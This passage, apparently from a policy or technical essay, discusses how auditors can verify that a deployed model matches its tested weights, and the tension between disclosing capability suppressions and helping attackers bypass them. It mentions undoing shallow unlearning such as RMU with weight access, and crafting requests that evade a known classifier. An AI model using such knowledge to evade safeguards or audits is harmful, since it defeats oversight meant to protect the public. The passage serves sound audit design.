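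The proofs take too much computation for routine use. In tests on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, the prototype needed about 72 times as much processor time as ordinary use, and 94 times under the heaviest load. An auditor could reduce the computation by checking a random sample, provided that the company didn't know in advance which answers it would have to prove. But the auditor would still need proofs for about 10,000 answers to have a 95% chance of catching an intervention that affects 0.03% of requests. Those proofs would take about as much processor time as 720,000 ordinary answers.

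A valid proof also doesn't show that the committed model is the one the auditor tested, so the auditor has to make the same commitment from the tested weights and compare the two. A steering vector or an adapter would change the calculation and should make the proof fail. A hidden instruction doesn't change the weights, so the proof would expose it only if it also covered the exact text the model received. Pogorelec adds that the team doesn't promise that its paper, formally verified protocol and running code match.

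### What a detailed declaration gives away

The records that help an auditor could also help someone get around the suppression. Knowing which layer an RMU run changed and what was in the forget set could help someone with a copy of the weights, and knowing which requests the classifier blocks could help someone using the API. In biology, even a list of target tasks could be sensitive, because a precise list of what a model must not know partly reveals what is dangerous.

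For suppressions in the weights, the risk from disclosure is smaller than it may seem. Anyone with the weights can undo a shallow suppression, such as RMU, without the forget set, so keeping its details secret adds little protection. If the developer really left the knowledge out of the model, the details won't help anyone recover it. Secrecy matters more for a classifier, because an attacker who knows its rules can write requests that avoid them.

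The developer can avoid much of the conflict by splitting the declaration into public and confidential parts. The affected domain, the approximate drop and the protected neighbours can usually be public, since users would discover many of them anyway. The training data, settings, classifier rules and most sensitive tasks can go to auditors in confidence. METR (2026), a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, is a precedent. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, and METR assessed the redactions on four criteria. An auditor could similarly confirm that the confidential part of the declaration is consistent with the public part, and that the damage stays within the stated tolerance.

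Confidential disclosure doesn't help a programmer who gets a poor answer and wants to know why. The auditor's report may be months old, and the developer may have changed the classifier since. For suppression at run time, showing a notice with each affected answer would solve this, but it would also alert attackers that they had been caught. The developer's software can't show such a notice when a capability is missing from the weights, because it can't identify which answers would have been better. Users then have only the public part of the declaration, and a company whose work falls near the boundary would have to run its own tests before relying on the model.
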